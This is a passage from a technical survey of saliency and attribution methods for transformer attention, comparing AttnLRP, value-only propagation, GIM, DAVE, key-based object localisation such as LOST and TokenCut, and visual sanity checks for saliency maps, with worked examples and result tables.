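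For the MLP, AttnLRP passes relevance through each activation function unchanged. In vision transformers it also uses a rule for linear layers that favours positive contributions because gradients in these models are especially noisy. Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA 2, Mixtral, Flan-T5 and vision transformers and found it more faithful than the alternatives. One backward pass also gives relevance scores for neurons inside the model. In one example, a language model completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic". The method helped identify the neuron behind this answer. Disabling that neuron and activating a different one changed the answer to "Desert".

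AttnLRP still multiplies by the attention score, so it has the same problem with constants. If we subtract ln 6 from all three keys, its patch scores become about 0.03, 0.11 and −0.003. The map now shows almost no evidence against the class, although the model is exactly the same.

The even splits are also somewhat arbitrary. You and colleagues illustrate this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a program multiplies 2 and 3 first, the halving rule assigns the three factors scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. To test this in a model, they built two small digit classifiers without a softmax that compute the same function but group the product of queries, keys and values differently. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. A standard transformer can't regroup the product because it applies the softmax before multiplying by the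 values, but the example shows that the values' larger share comes from the order of the multiplications.

### Which version agrees with removing a token?

You et al. compared value-only propagation and AttnLRP with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output falls when one token is removed. They used BERT on two sets of film reviews and removed each token by masking it in the attention layers, which removed both its key and its value.

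For a single head, this score has a simple formula. Without patch j, the remaining weights grow by a factor of 1/(1 − a_j), and the class score falls by

a_j (g·v_j − y) / (1 − a_j)

This is the softmax derivative divided by 1 − a_j. The three patches score −0.09, 0.36 and −0.24. Removing patch 1 would raise the class score from 0.16 to 0.25, but both value-only propagation and AttnLRP give patch 1 a positive score.

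The table gives the average correlation with leave-one-out and the results of a cumulative removal test. The test measures the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first, so a larger gap is better.

| Method | SST: correlation | SST: removal gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
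| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Value-only | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Value-only propagation agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on the short SST reviews, but the two are practically tied on the longer IMDB reviews. When You et al. switched layers one at a time from AttnLRP to the value-only rule, the middle and later layers produced the largest gains.

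They attribute the error to the softmax rule and suggest two reasons. One is that the rule spreads relevance evenly when the attention scores are all equal. This isn't quite right, because equal scores of zero give the keys no relevance, while equal scores of 5 produce the same attention but can give the keys large positive and negative relevance. The arbitrary constant looks like a better explanation of the error. Their other reason is that a derivative describes only small changes, and removing a token is a large one.

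Leave-one-out is also a doubtful standard. On the IMDB reviews, its ranking did far worse in the removal test than that of either propagation method. A long review may contain several phrases that support the same verdict, so removing any one of them changes little. A method that gives high scores to all of them will then differ from leave-one-out but still predict the effect of removing them all.

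### When the softmax hides an important score

The same redundancy can occur inside an attention head. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, describe a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens with values of 1, 1 and 0. If either of the first two attention scores is removed, the softmax moves its weight to the other token, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. The output changes only if both scores are removed.

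The gradient is also zero for these scores, because the softmax derivative is a_j (g·v_j − y) and g·v_j equals y for both tokens. The queries and keys that produce the two scores therefore get no credit, even though together they determine all of the head's attention.

To check whether this happens in practice, Edin and colleagues searched language models for attention heads where several positions contributed substantially. They removed the two largest attention scores separately and then together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects.

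Their method, GIM (gradient interaction modifications), changes the backward pass in three ways and leaves the model's prediction alone:

- It treats the normalisation divisor as a constant, as Ali and colleagues do.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities, as AttnLRP does.
- It recomputes the softmax with a temperature of 2, which means dividing the attention scores by 2, and uses these flatter weights for the gradient.

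Raising the temperature helps because it gives more weight to tokens that differ from the redundant ones. Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.49 and contribute 1 per unit of attention, while a third has a weight of 0.02 and contributes nothing. The derivative with respect to each of the first two scores is 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0098. At a temperature of 2, the weights are about 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092, and the derivative rises to 0.042, ignoring the constant factor from dividing the scores by the temperature.

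But flatter weights can also change the sign of a derivative where there is no redundancy. In the three-patch model, the flatter weights are about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and the head's average contribution falls to just below zero because patch 3 gets more weight. The derivative for patch 1 goes from −0.036 to 0.049. Under GIM, more attention to patch 1 would appear to help the class, when in the actual model it hurts.

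Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven language models and six datasets. The table gives the average relative drop in the output (higher is better) as they removed the highest-ranked tokens from claims in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. It leaves out the two Gemma models, for which they have no AttnLRP results.

| Method | LLaMA 1B | LLaMA 3B | LLaMA 8B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
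| Gradient-times-input | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Value-only | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AttnLRP | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| GIM | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

GIM and AttnLRP are about equally good on this measure. GIM does better on four of the five models when the lowest-ranked tokens are removed first, and it does better slightly more often across all the datasets. Most of its advantage over plain gradients comes from the first two changes. The temperature helps further on most models but sometimes makes the results worse on the small Qwen model, whose gradients are about a hundred times larger than the others'. Edin and colleagues picked the temperature using two of the six datasets, and they acknowledge that it may help for reasons unrelated to self-repair.

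The value-only results, which seem to contradict the findings on BERT, may be poor because of the MLP rather than attention. In LLaMA and Qwen, the MLP multiplies two computed vectors, and gradient-times-input counts such a product twice. BERT's MLP has no such product. AttnLRP and GIM correct for this double counting, but the value-only version in this comparison corrects only the attention and the normalisation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) also notes that early versions of the method applied relevance rules inside the attention blocks but not to the activations in the MLP. A fair test of the query-key path would change only the attention rule, as You and colleagues did layer by layer.

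Researchers also disagree about what a good score should be. Edin and colleagues compare redundant tokens to two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so both soldiers are responsible. Under leave-one-out, neither would be responsible, because removing one shot changes nothing. Edin and colleagues' view is probably the better one for finding which evidence the model relied on, while leave-one-out shows what would happen if one patch were covered.

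### Relevance for position

A token's position also affects where attention goes. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier relevance methods give no separate credit to position. They add rules for the two common ways of encoding it.

Many vision transformers add a learned position vector P to each patch's content vector E. For each entry of the sum, P receives a fraction P/(P + E) of the relevance and E receives the rest. Many language models instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. In these models, the position receives half of the relevance that AttnLRP assigns to the rotated query and to the rotated key. Value-only propagation would assign it none, because this kind of position information enters only through queries and keys. A token's final score is the positive relevance of its content plus the positive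 relevance of its position in every layer.

They tested the method on DeiT, a family of vision transformers. On the base-size model, it scored 54.97 when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, compared with 52.19 for AttnLRP (higher is better), and 9.92 when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, compared with 10.78 (lower is better). On the smallest model, AttnLRP did better on the second test, with 2.80 compared with 3.58. Overlap with object outlines improved slightly for all three sizes.

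For a LLaMA 2 model trained on film reviews, Bakish and colleagues added words in ranked order and measured the area under the curve. AttnLRP scored 0.779, position alone scored 0.771, and the combination scored 0.796. On multiple-choice questions with LLaMA 3, position alone did slightly better than AttnLRP (0.374 versus 0.365).

Bakish and colleagues conclude that position carries a large part of the signal, but their rule allows another reading. In the LLaMA models, the position score is half the relevance of the queries and keys, which also depend on what the tokens contain. The "position only" map is therefore close to a map of the query-key path, and the result suggests that this path ranks words almost as well as the full method. Part of the gain also comes from how they add up the layers. Without the separate positive sums for each layer, the combined method scored only 0.759, below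 AttnLRP.

### Separate maps for each projection

AttnLRP's backward pass already assigns relevance to every entry of the query, key and value tensors, so adding up the entries for each token would give a separate map for each tensor. The value map would show which patches supplied the content, and the key map would show which patches attracted or repelled attention. The query map would be almost empty in the last layer of a ViT, where only the class token's query affects the prediction, but earlier layers would have a query score for every patch. The usual final map adds all this relevance together, which in the three-patch model hides that patch 1 helps the prediction through its value and hurts it through its key.

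*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) plots the value projection separately, showing how much each of its columns contributes to the class token's value in OpenCLIP and DINOv2 for 500 ImageNet photographs. The same columns dominate across photographs. Each column corresponds to one channel of the token's vector rather than a place in the image, so the plots are not saliency maps and don't show which patches matter.

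### Integrating from a baseline

Integrated gradients also avoid counting products twice, because their scores add up to the change in the output between the baseline (the input where the path starts) and the real input. If all the tokens in the three-patch model grow from zero to their actual vectors, the scores, with queries, keys and values included, total 0.16 instead of 0.58.

*LIG*, short for layer-wise integrated gradients, applies this inside a single layer of BERT. It computes one set of scores from the layer's input tokens to each head's output and another from the heads' outputs to the layer's output. It multiplies the two sets for each head and sums the products over all heads. For comparison, it also computes scores for the whole layer directly. If the split into attention and MLP is sound, these should match the summed scores.

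The choice of baseline mattered far more for attention than for the MLP. The options were a zero vector and the vector of the token whose output LIG is explaining. Using the token's own vector as the baseline for every input measures what the other tokens add by differing from it. On 1,700 sentences from a corpus of news text, this choice gave the smallest average distance between the two results, 0.214. With zero as the baseline for the whole layer, the smallest distance was 0.769.

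A token used as its own baseline never changes along the path, so its own score is zero in both results. This automatic match reduces the distance, but it doesn't make the token's own vector a better baseline. When *LIG* filled in an estimate of the missing score for the whole layer, the best distance rose to 0.784. The token's own contribution therefore seems to account for most of the disagreement.

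The measure also compares LIG only with itself, and no test removed tokens to check whether the scores predict the effect. LIG explains how far a layer's output vector moves from its baseline, so its scores are the same for every class. In one example sentence, the scores concentrated on neighbouring words in the first layers, reached more distant related words around layer 4, and spread over the whole sentence from layer 9.

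### DAVE

In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) return to the value-only approach for vision transformers and give a general reason for it. They write each layer as an input-dependent matrix L(X) applied to the input X, plus a bias. For attention, L(X) contains the attention weights and the value and output projections. The layer's derivative then has two parts. One is L(X) itself, which they call the effective transformation. The other describes how L(X) changes with X.

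DAVE keeps the first part, which for attention gives the value terms, and discards the second, which gives the key and query terms. Wróbel and colleagues discard the second part because it can magnify tiny changes in the image and obscure the stable part of the signal. They treat normalisation and activation functions the same way, using the same fixed slope for activations as DecompX.

The effective transformation still produces grid patterns along the edges of the patches. To remove them, DAVE computes maps for 50 copies of the image, each slightly rotated and with a little noise added, then rotates the maps back and averages them. It multiplies the result by the pixel values. The attention weights change from one copy to the next, but DAVE never counts a patch's effect on those weights when scoring the patch.

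The table shows two percentages for ImageNet photographs. The first is how often the map's brightest point lies on the correct object, and the second is how much of the map's total saliency lies inside the object's bounding box.

| Method | ViT: brightest point | ViT: share in box | DeiT-III: brightest point | DeiT-III: share in box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 32.67 | 55.33 | 30.01 | 67.32 |
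| Chefer's relevance method | 54.98 | 80.82 | 52.27 | 81.94 |
| AttnLRP | 58.40 | 60.75 | 53.84 | 77.65 |
| DAVE | 60.19 | 78.60 | 65.76 | 82.43 |

DAVE does best on three of the four measures. It also averages over rotated copies of the image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out queries and keys. Averaging alone doesn't explain the gain, since ordinary gradients averaged over noisy copies reached only 34.27 on the first measure for the ViT. But a version of AttnLRP with the same rotations might close much of the gap. Maps also score higher on both measures when they cover the object, whether or not the model used the background. In a deletion test that removed the least important pixels first, the class probability fell least with DAVE.

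*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) searches for a soft mask over the image that preserves the model's output. It needs no propagation rule because the queries, keys and values affect the output through the model's ordinary forward pass. The resulting map shows which pixels are sufficient for the output, but not whether they affected it through the queries, keys or values.

### Explaining the attention scores themselves

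To explain some predictions, we mainly need to explain where a head attends. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's earlier diagrams of a language model's computation, which held the attention weights fixed, as value-only propagation does. When the model answered a multiple-choice question with "B", the diagram showed that the answer came from the token "B", but not why the model had attended to that token rather than to "A" or "C".

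Their solution uses the fact that the attention score is a product of two vectors. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few recognisable features, splits the vectors at the query and key positions. If the query token's vector is a sum of features f_m and the key token's vector is a sum of features h_n, then, apart from biases and reconstruction errors,

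s = Σ_m Σ_n (W_Q f_m)·(W_K h_n) / √d

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. In the multiple-choice example, a "correct answer" feature at the correct option raised that option's attention score. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed this feature at the correct option and added it to another, Claude 3.5 Haiku switched its answer.

The clearest case against value-only explanations is a pair of yes-or-no questions, one asking whether a banana is yellow and the other whether it is red. In both, the model drew on broadly similar features at the word "banana", but different heads carried them. One group attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another when it didn't. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one on the query side shifted the attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A value-only map would highlight "banana" for both questions but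 would not show the colour comparison that decided the answer.

They also saw a form of self-repair. To stop the model from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", a name from earlier in the text, they had to change a feature in roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, probably because later heads otherwise compensate for the change.

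The method explains attention scores but not attention weights, which also depend on the scores of all the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues can list the feature pairs at every position, but they still have to look through them by hand to find out why a head ignored a token. The softmax derivative could partly fill this gap, because multiplying a pair's contribution to s_j by dy/ds_j estimates its effect on the output, including the effect of taking attention from other tokens. If one pair of features contributed about 0.9 to patch 1's attention score in the three-patch model, half of the total, its estimated effect on the class score would be 0.9 × (−0.036), or about −0.03. The pair would look important for attention but slightly lower the class score.

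## Maps read directly from key, query and value features

Some maps compare the key, query or value vectors directly, so they need neither a class score nor a gradient. For example, two patches with similar keys get similar attention scores from any query, so grouping patches by their keys may separate an object from its background.

### Finding an object from its keys

Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, introduced LOST, which draws a box around one object per image. It runs a small DINO model and joins the last-layer keys of all six heads into one vector per patch. The remaining steps are:

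1. Connect two patches if the dot product of their keys is zero or more.
2. Choose the patch with the fewest connections as the seed. This assumes that the object covers less of the image than the background and that its patches mostly resemble each other.
3. Take the 100 patches with the fewest connections and keep those connected to the seed.
4. Add up the keys of these patches, and mark every patch whose key has a dot product of zero or more with the sum.
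5. Keep the marked region that contains the seed and draw a box around it.

The connection counts from step 2 already form a map, in which the patches with the fewest connections are brightest.

The usual measure, CorLoc, is the percentage of images in which the Jaccard score between the predicted box and a true box is above 0.5. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, LOST scored 61.9. Boxes taken from DINO's attention maps scored 45.8 with the best head and between 21.6 and 36.2 with the others. Using the seed alone, without step 3, lowered LOST's score to 38.3.

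Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, replaced the seed with a division of the whole image. Their method, TokenCut, gives two patches a connection of 1 if the cosine similarity of their keys is at least 0.2, and 0.00001 otherwise. If E is the matrix of connections and D is the diagonal matrix of its row sums, TokenCut solves

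(D − E) y = λ D y

and takes the solution y with the second-smallest λ. This approximately splits the patches into two groups with weak connections between them, relative to each group's total connections. Patches with above-average entries in y form one group, and the group that contains the largest absolute entry counts as the object. TokenCut scored 68.8.

Neither method takes a class as input. Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on a frozen DINO model and paired its predicted labels with TokenCut's boxes. The boxes located the object in 65.4% of ImageNet photographs, but they did not depend on the classifier's predictions.

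### Which vectors work best

*Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (Amir, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) used DINO's keys to find objects that several photographs have in common. Amir and colleagues clustered the patches of all the photographs together and used attention maps to vote on which clusters were foreground. They also matched corresponding points, such as two animals' tails, between pairs of photographs. The table compares choices of vector for these two tasks and for LOST. The matching results are for the last layer, without the information from neighbouring patches that Amir and colleagues normally add.

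| Vector | LOST (CorLoc) | Shared objects (Jaccard score) | Points matched correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 61.9 | 79.5 | 47.1 |
| Query | 30.8 | 72.7 | 42.6 |
| Value | 50.5 | 49.2 | 41.6 |
| Output token | – | 69.2 | 46.1 |

Keys did best in all three tasks. Queries beat values at finding shared objects but did much worse than values in LOST, possibly because LOST uses the signs of raw dot products. If all the queries share a large component, almost every pair of patches looks similar by this measure, whereas clustering by distance ignores a shared component.

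Keys do not work best in every model. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) ran LOST with keys for DINOv2, DINO's successor, but with values for OpenCLIP and the supervised model DeiT-III. DINOv2 scored only 35.3, although it outperforms DINO on most tasks.

The cause was a small share of patch tokens, about 2%, whose final vectors were roughly ten times as long as those of the others. They mostly appeared in plain background areas. A linear classifier identified aircraft models with 79.1% accuracy from one of these tokens, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary patch token. Their positions were harder to predict, with 22.8% accuracy compared with 41.7% for ordinary tokens. These tokens therefore hold information about the whole image, and a map that draws their scores over their original patches puts that information in the wrong place.

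Darcet and colleagues retrained the models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that can hold this information instead. DINOv2's score rose to 55.4, while OpenCLIP's fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1. OpenCLIP's maps showed bright background spots when made from keys or queries but not from values, so the value projection seems to remove whatever makes the tokens at those spots unusual. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), which adds registers at test time, found only a marginal improvement for OpenCLIP. The original DINO doesn't produce these unusual tokens, and *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) calls it an exception among modern vision transformers.

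Even with registers, a patch's vector depends on its surroundings. *Object Context Leaves a Halo* (2026) changed the context around identical patches in DINOv2. In the version with registers, the vectors of background patches within about 16 pixels of an object changed 8–20% more than those of distant background patches. The effect was strongest in the middle layers and faded towards the output, which is a reason to prefer late layers for locating objects.

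Key maps work worst with supervised models. With a supervised DeiT, LOST scored 16.9, and *TokenCut* (2022), a longer version of Wang and colleagues' work, reports a score of 2.39. Amir and colleagues plotted the keys from 50 animal photographs and found that DINO's keys grouped by body part across species, while a supervised model's keys grouped by species regardless of body part. DeiT must use information about objects, since it was trained to classify them, but if the keys throughout a photograph mostly encode its class, they may not differ enough to separate the object from the background.

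### Comparing values with a text

MaskCLIP uses CLIP's values to label the regions of an image. It skips the last layer's query-key comparison, passes each patch's value through the linear layers that follow, and takes the cosine similarity with the text vector t:

score_i = cos(P W_O v_i, t)

Here W_O is the output projection and P is the final projection into the space that images and texts share. Each text gives a different map, and the scores can be negative.

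In the three-patch model, the classifier's vector g takes the place of the text. The dot products g·v_i are the attention gradients that GAE and LeGrad use, and they equal 0.1, 1 and −2. The cosine also removes the length of each value, so the scores become 0.89, 0.89 and −0.45. Patches 1 and 2 tie because their values point in the same direction, although patch 2 contributes five times as much to the class score.

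MaskCLIP can also give its highest score to a patch that the class token barely attends to. This suits region labelling, where a dog at the edge of a photograph should still be labelled as a dog. It is a weakness in an explanation, but perhaps a small one in practice, given how well MaskCLIP did in Zhao and colleagues' deletion test.

### Projecting tokens onto the classes

*Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) applies the classifier to patch tokens instead of values. The classifier's matrix E has one row per class, so E x_i gives patch token x_i a score for every class. This works in any layer because all layers use vectors of the same length.

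They tested several vision transformers on five photographs from each class of an ImageNet subset with object outlines. In a base-size ViT with 32-pixel patches, the correct class ranked first for 60.7% of the last layer's patch tokens. The figure was 71.9% for patches on the object and 56.2% for patches outside it. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) also found that, in a ViT with 16-pixel patches, applying the classifier to a single patch token from the last layer gave 75.8% accuracy on average, compared with 84.2% for the class token. A class map of this kind from the last layer can therefore highlight much of the background.

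When Vilas and colleagues set the attention weights between different patches to zero, the share of last-layer tokens for which the correct class ranked first fell from 60.7% to 0.12%, so patches can't build up this information alone. When they removed the object's patches from the input, the share among the remaining patches fell from 56.2% to 38.7%. The background must therefore provide some evidence for the class by itself, such as a habitat where an animal often appears.

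In a ViT that classifies from the class token, the final patch tokens encode the class but do not affect the prediction. In every model Vilas and colleagues tested, the share of images with at least one patch token that ranked the correct class first was higher than the model's accuracy, so some misclassified images had such a token.

Their perturbation tests support a map other than E x_i. To compute it, they apply the classifier to the class token in each layer, differentiate the loss for the chosen class with respect to that layer's attention weights, reverse the sign, and sum over heads and layers. This is close to LeGrad, and by the attention-gradient identity it depends on the values. Removing patches in the order of this map gave results similar to those of Chefer and colleagues' older method. Accuracy held steady or improved when they removed up to 60% of the patches, starting with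 the least important.

For comparison, Vilas and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier for every token position and layer, using ten images per class. In some layers these classifiers recognised the class more accurately than E did, but their scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered when removed.

### Plotting queries and keys together

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plots the queries and keys of many inputs as points in one picture per head. The aim is for a query to appear close to the keys it attends to, but a dot product also depends on the lengths of the vectors, and the queries and keys often form separate clouds. *AttentionViz* therefore makes two adjustments that leave attention unchanged. It adds the same vector to every key so that the two clouds have the same centre, and it multiplies all queries by a number c and all keys by 1/c. Standard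 methods then reduce the vectors to two or three dimensions.

Before that reduction, distance is a good substitute for attention. The rank correlation between cosine distance and dot product averaged −0.87 for a ViT with 32-pixel patches and −0.94 for BERT.

The plots of the ViT revealed several kinds of head:

- One head grouped patches by hue and another by brightness, wherever the patches were in the image.
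- One head arranged striped patterns by the width and angle of the stripes.
- Four heads in the first two layers attended to the nearest patch on the left, on the right, above or below. Heads in the next two layers attended along whole rows or columns.
- One early head attended from each patch only to itself. Its query and key matrices were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94.

The first two findings came from artificial images of colour gradients and stripes, but heads may mix several criteria on photographs. The tool showed only ten images at a time for this ViT, and its reduction to two dimensions can distort distances. One of the experts who tried the tool asked how to know whether to trust the shapes.

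These plots help explain why a head attends where it does. If a head matches patches by hue, a patch of blue sky may get a large weight only because the patch attending to it is also blue. The plots omit the values, which Yeh and colleagues leave to future work because it is unclear how to display them alongside queries and keys.

### The arbitrary choice of coordinates

Yeh and colleagues' rescaling is one case of a more general change. Take any invertible matrix M and replace every query q in a head with Mq and every key k with M⁻ᵀk, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The attention scores stay the same:

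(Mq)·(M⁻ᵀk) = qᵀ Mᵀ M⁻ᵀ k = q·k

In a standard ViT, replacing W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with M⁻ᵀ W_K, and changing any biases in the same way, produces exactly these queries and keys. The new model makes the same predictions for every image. But the dot product of two keys becomes

(M⁻ᵀk_i)·(M⁻ᵀk_j) = k_iᵀ (MᵀM)⁻¹ k_j

Multiplying every key by a matrix M preserves the dot products k_i·k_j for all possible keys only if MᵀM is the identity matrix, which means that M is a rotation or reflection. Any other M changes some of the lengths and similarities that a key map displays.

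The table gives an example with three patches, in which M doubles the first coordinate of the query and halves the second.

| | Original model | Equivalent model |
|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 1) | (2, 0.5) |
| Key of patch A | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Key of patch B | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Key of patch C | (4, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Dot products of the query with A, B, C | 3, 1, 4 | 3, 1, 4 |
| Cosine similarity of A and B | 0.6 | −0.6 |
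| Lengths of keys A, B, C | 2.24, 2.24, 4 | 2.24, 2.24, 2 |

LOST and TokenCut would connect patches A and B in the original model but not in the equivalent one. Patch C's key goes from the longest to the shortest.

Adding a constant to all the keys can also change the map. If we subtract 0.5 from the three-patch model's keys of ln 6, ln 3 and 0, the keys become 1.29, 0.60 and −0.50. Patch 3 then has the fewest connections, so LOST selects it as the seed. If we subtract 1.5 instead, LOST selects patch 1, although the attention weights are the same in both cases. Darcet and colleagues manually added a constant to the dot products to deal with a related problem, which is that different models' features may need different thresholds.

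Multiplying the values by an invertible matrix M and the output projection by M⁻¹ leaves the projected output unchanged. A map made from raw values therefore also depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. MaskCLIP avoids this problem by applying the output projection before it compares any features.

The choice of coordinates may also help explain a negative result. Ghiasi and colleagues adjusted random-noise images to maximise one entry of the patches' vectors. For keys, queries and values, this produced fine, uninterpretable patterns that looked much the same in early and late layers. The same procedure gave recognisable textures and objects for the hidden entries of the MLP. They suggest that keys, queries and values represent too many concepts in 768 entries, whereas the MLP's hidden layer has 3,072. A single entry of a key also has no special status, because another choice of M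 would mix it with the others. The MLP applies its activation function to each hidden entry separately, so those entries can't be mixed freely without changing the model.

### Why key maps can still work

Training does not choose M at random. Many models train with weight decay, which favours small weights. Among all the equivalent versions of a head, the sum of the squared weights in the query and key matrices is

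tr(P W_Q W_Qᵀ) + tr(P⁻¹ W_K W_Kᵀ),  with P = MᵀM

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If both weight matrices have full rank, exactly one P minimises this sum, and P determines all the similarities between keys. Weight decay therefore favours one set of similarities over the others. This is only a tendency, because training also depends on the optimiser and may stop before it reaches the minimum. It also doesn't settle the constant that all keys can share if, as is common, the biases are exempt from weight decay.

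Tests on photographs give more direct evidence that a key map can be useful for finding objects, once someone has checked it on the model being used. TokenCut scored 66.2 with MoCo-v3 and 61.5 with MAE, two other models trained without labels, so its success is not specific to DINO. It needed a similarity threshold of 0.3 for these models, instead of 0.2.

LOST's map of key similarities is weaker evidence about a prediction because it compares all 384 dimensions of the keys. In the last layer of the small DINO model, a patch's key affects the class token only through six dot products, one per head.

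A similarity measure that doesn't depend on M does not necessarily produce a better map. Siméoni and colleagues also tried a version of LOST that measures the similarity of patches i and j by q_i·k_j + k_i·q_j, which is the same for every choice of M. It scored 30.8, half the score of the version that compares keys directly.

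## Checking maps by eye and against object outlines

Most people first judge a saliency map by looking at it, and this is a good way to find a broken one. If the map for "dog" is identical to the map for "cat", it doesn't explain either class score. If the same corner lights up for every photograph, something other than the image's content is probably causing it.

A good-looking map is weak evidence that the method works. An edge detector traces the outline of a dog without using the classifier at all, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) warns that saliency maps can look coherent while having nothing to do with the model's decision. Viewers also can't tell the method's mistakes from the model's just by looking at a map. If a map highlights the grass behind a cow, the method may be wrong, or the model may really be using the grass.

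### A procedure for looking

A visual check is more informative when it leaves little room for choosing flattering examples:

1. Fix the images before making any maps, and show all of them, including those the model misclassifies.
2. Include photographs with two kinds of object, and make one map for each class.
3. Make separate maps for the queries, keys and values in several layers. Use one colour scale for all maps in the same units.
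4. Keep the signs, with a neutral colour at zero.
5. Show the original grid of patch scores beside the smoothed overlay.

In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) follows the first rule by showing one example per dataset from a fixed training run, including errors. In *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures*, Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) reuse the photographs from the papers they compare their work with.

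The second rule quickly reveals maps that don't depend on the target class. The supplement to *LeGrad* includes a numerical version of this check based on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images. Rollout scored 0 for sensitivity to the target class, Chefer and colleagues' relevance method scored 0.95, and LeGrad scored 0.97.

The shared colour scale in the third rule works for relevance scores because the query, key and value terms are all parts of the same total. Attention weights and gradients shown side by side need separate scales because they have different units.

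Signed maps are often easier to read when they explain the difference between two scores. Cui and colleagues asked LXMERT whether a photograph contained a zebra. Signed maps of a single answer's score were hard to interpret, but in a map of the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", the zebra supported "yes" and an elephant supported "no". The map is plausible because a person would expect this result, but Cui and colleagues did not remove either animal to see whether the answer changed.

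### What the display can hide

A 14-by-14 map contains 196 numbers, which the usual overlay stretches over 50,176 pixels. Interpolation replaces the square patches with smooth slopes that can appear to follow an object's edge, even though the method scored nothing smaller than a patch. Angelakis warns that enlarged maps of medical images can look more anatomically precise than the evidence supports.

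Before the overlay, most software rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1:

(score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

In the three-patch model, the contributions to the class score are 0.06, 0.30 and −0.20. Clipping the negative score to zero and rescaling gives 0.2, 1 and 0, so evidence against the class looks like empty background. Rescaling without clipping gives 0.52, 1 and 0. A patch that contributed nothing would then score 0.4 and look moderately important.

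Rescaling also hides how large the contributions are. Contributions of 0.001, 0.005 and 0 produce the same picture as 0.06, 0.30 and 0, so a map of tiny contributions can look as strong as any other. Printing the original minimum and maximum next to each map avoids this problem.

A single extreme patch can dim the rest of a saliency map. If one background patch scores 50 and the patches on the object score 5, the object appears at a tenth of full brightness. Capping the highest scores makes the object visible again but hides how extreme the background patch was.

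### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check in 2018 that doesn't depend on anyone's idea of a good map. It replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time or cumulatively, usually starting from the output. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the model learned. A second version trains the model on shuffled labels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that two older gradient methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the first version, and calls the checks necessary but not sufficient.

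Checking that a map changes when the model's weights are randomized is not sufficient. A map of fresh random numbers passes because it changes completely every time. Rollout can also pass, because it depends on the queries and keys in every layer, even though it gives the same map for every class. If only the classification head's weights change, rollout and raw attention stay exactly the same.

Recent work has applied the check to vision transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* randomised a ViT variant from the deepest layer backwards, and the correlations between the old and new maps fell below 0.5. Most of the change came early in the process, and randomising further layers made little difference. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the attention layers of a small DeiT in stages and reports,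 based on example images, that this destroyed the maps.

Angelakis measured the change in several ways, using 28 medical images and small ViTs with about 250,000 parameters. The table compares the maps before and after randomising all the weights. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10% of their top patches.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
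| Angelakis's built-in patch scores | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |

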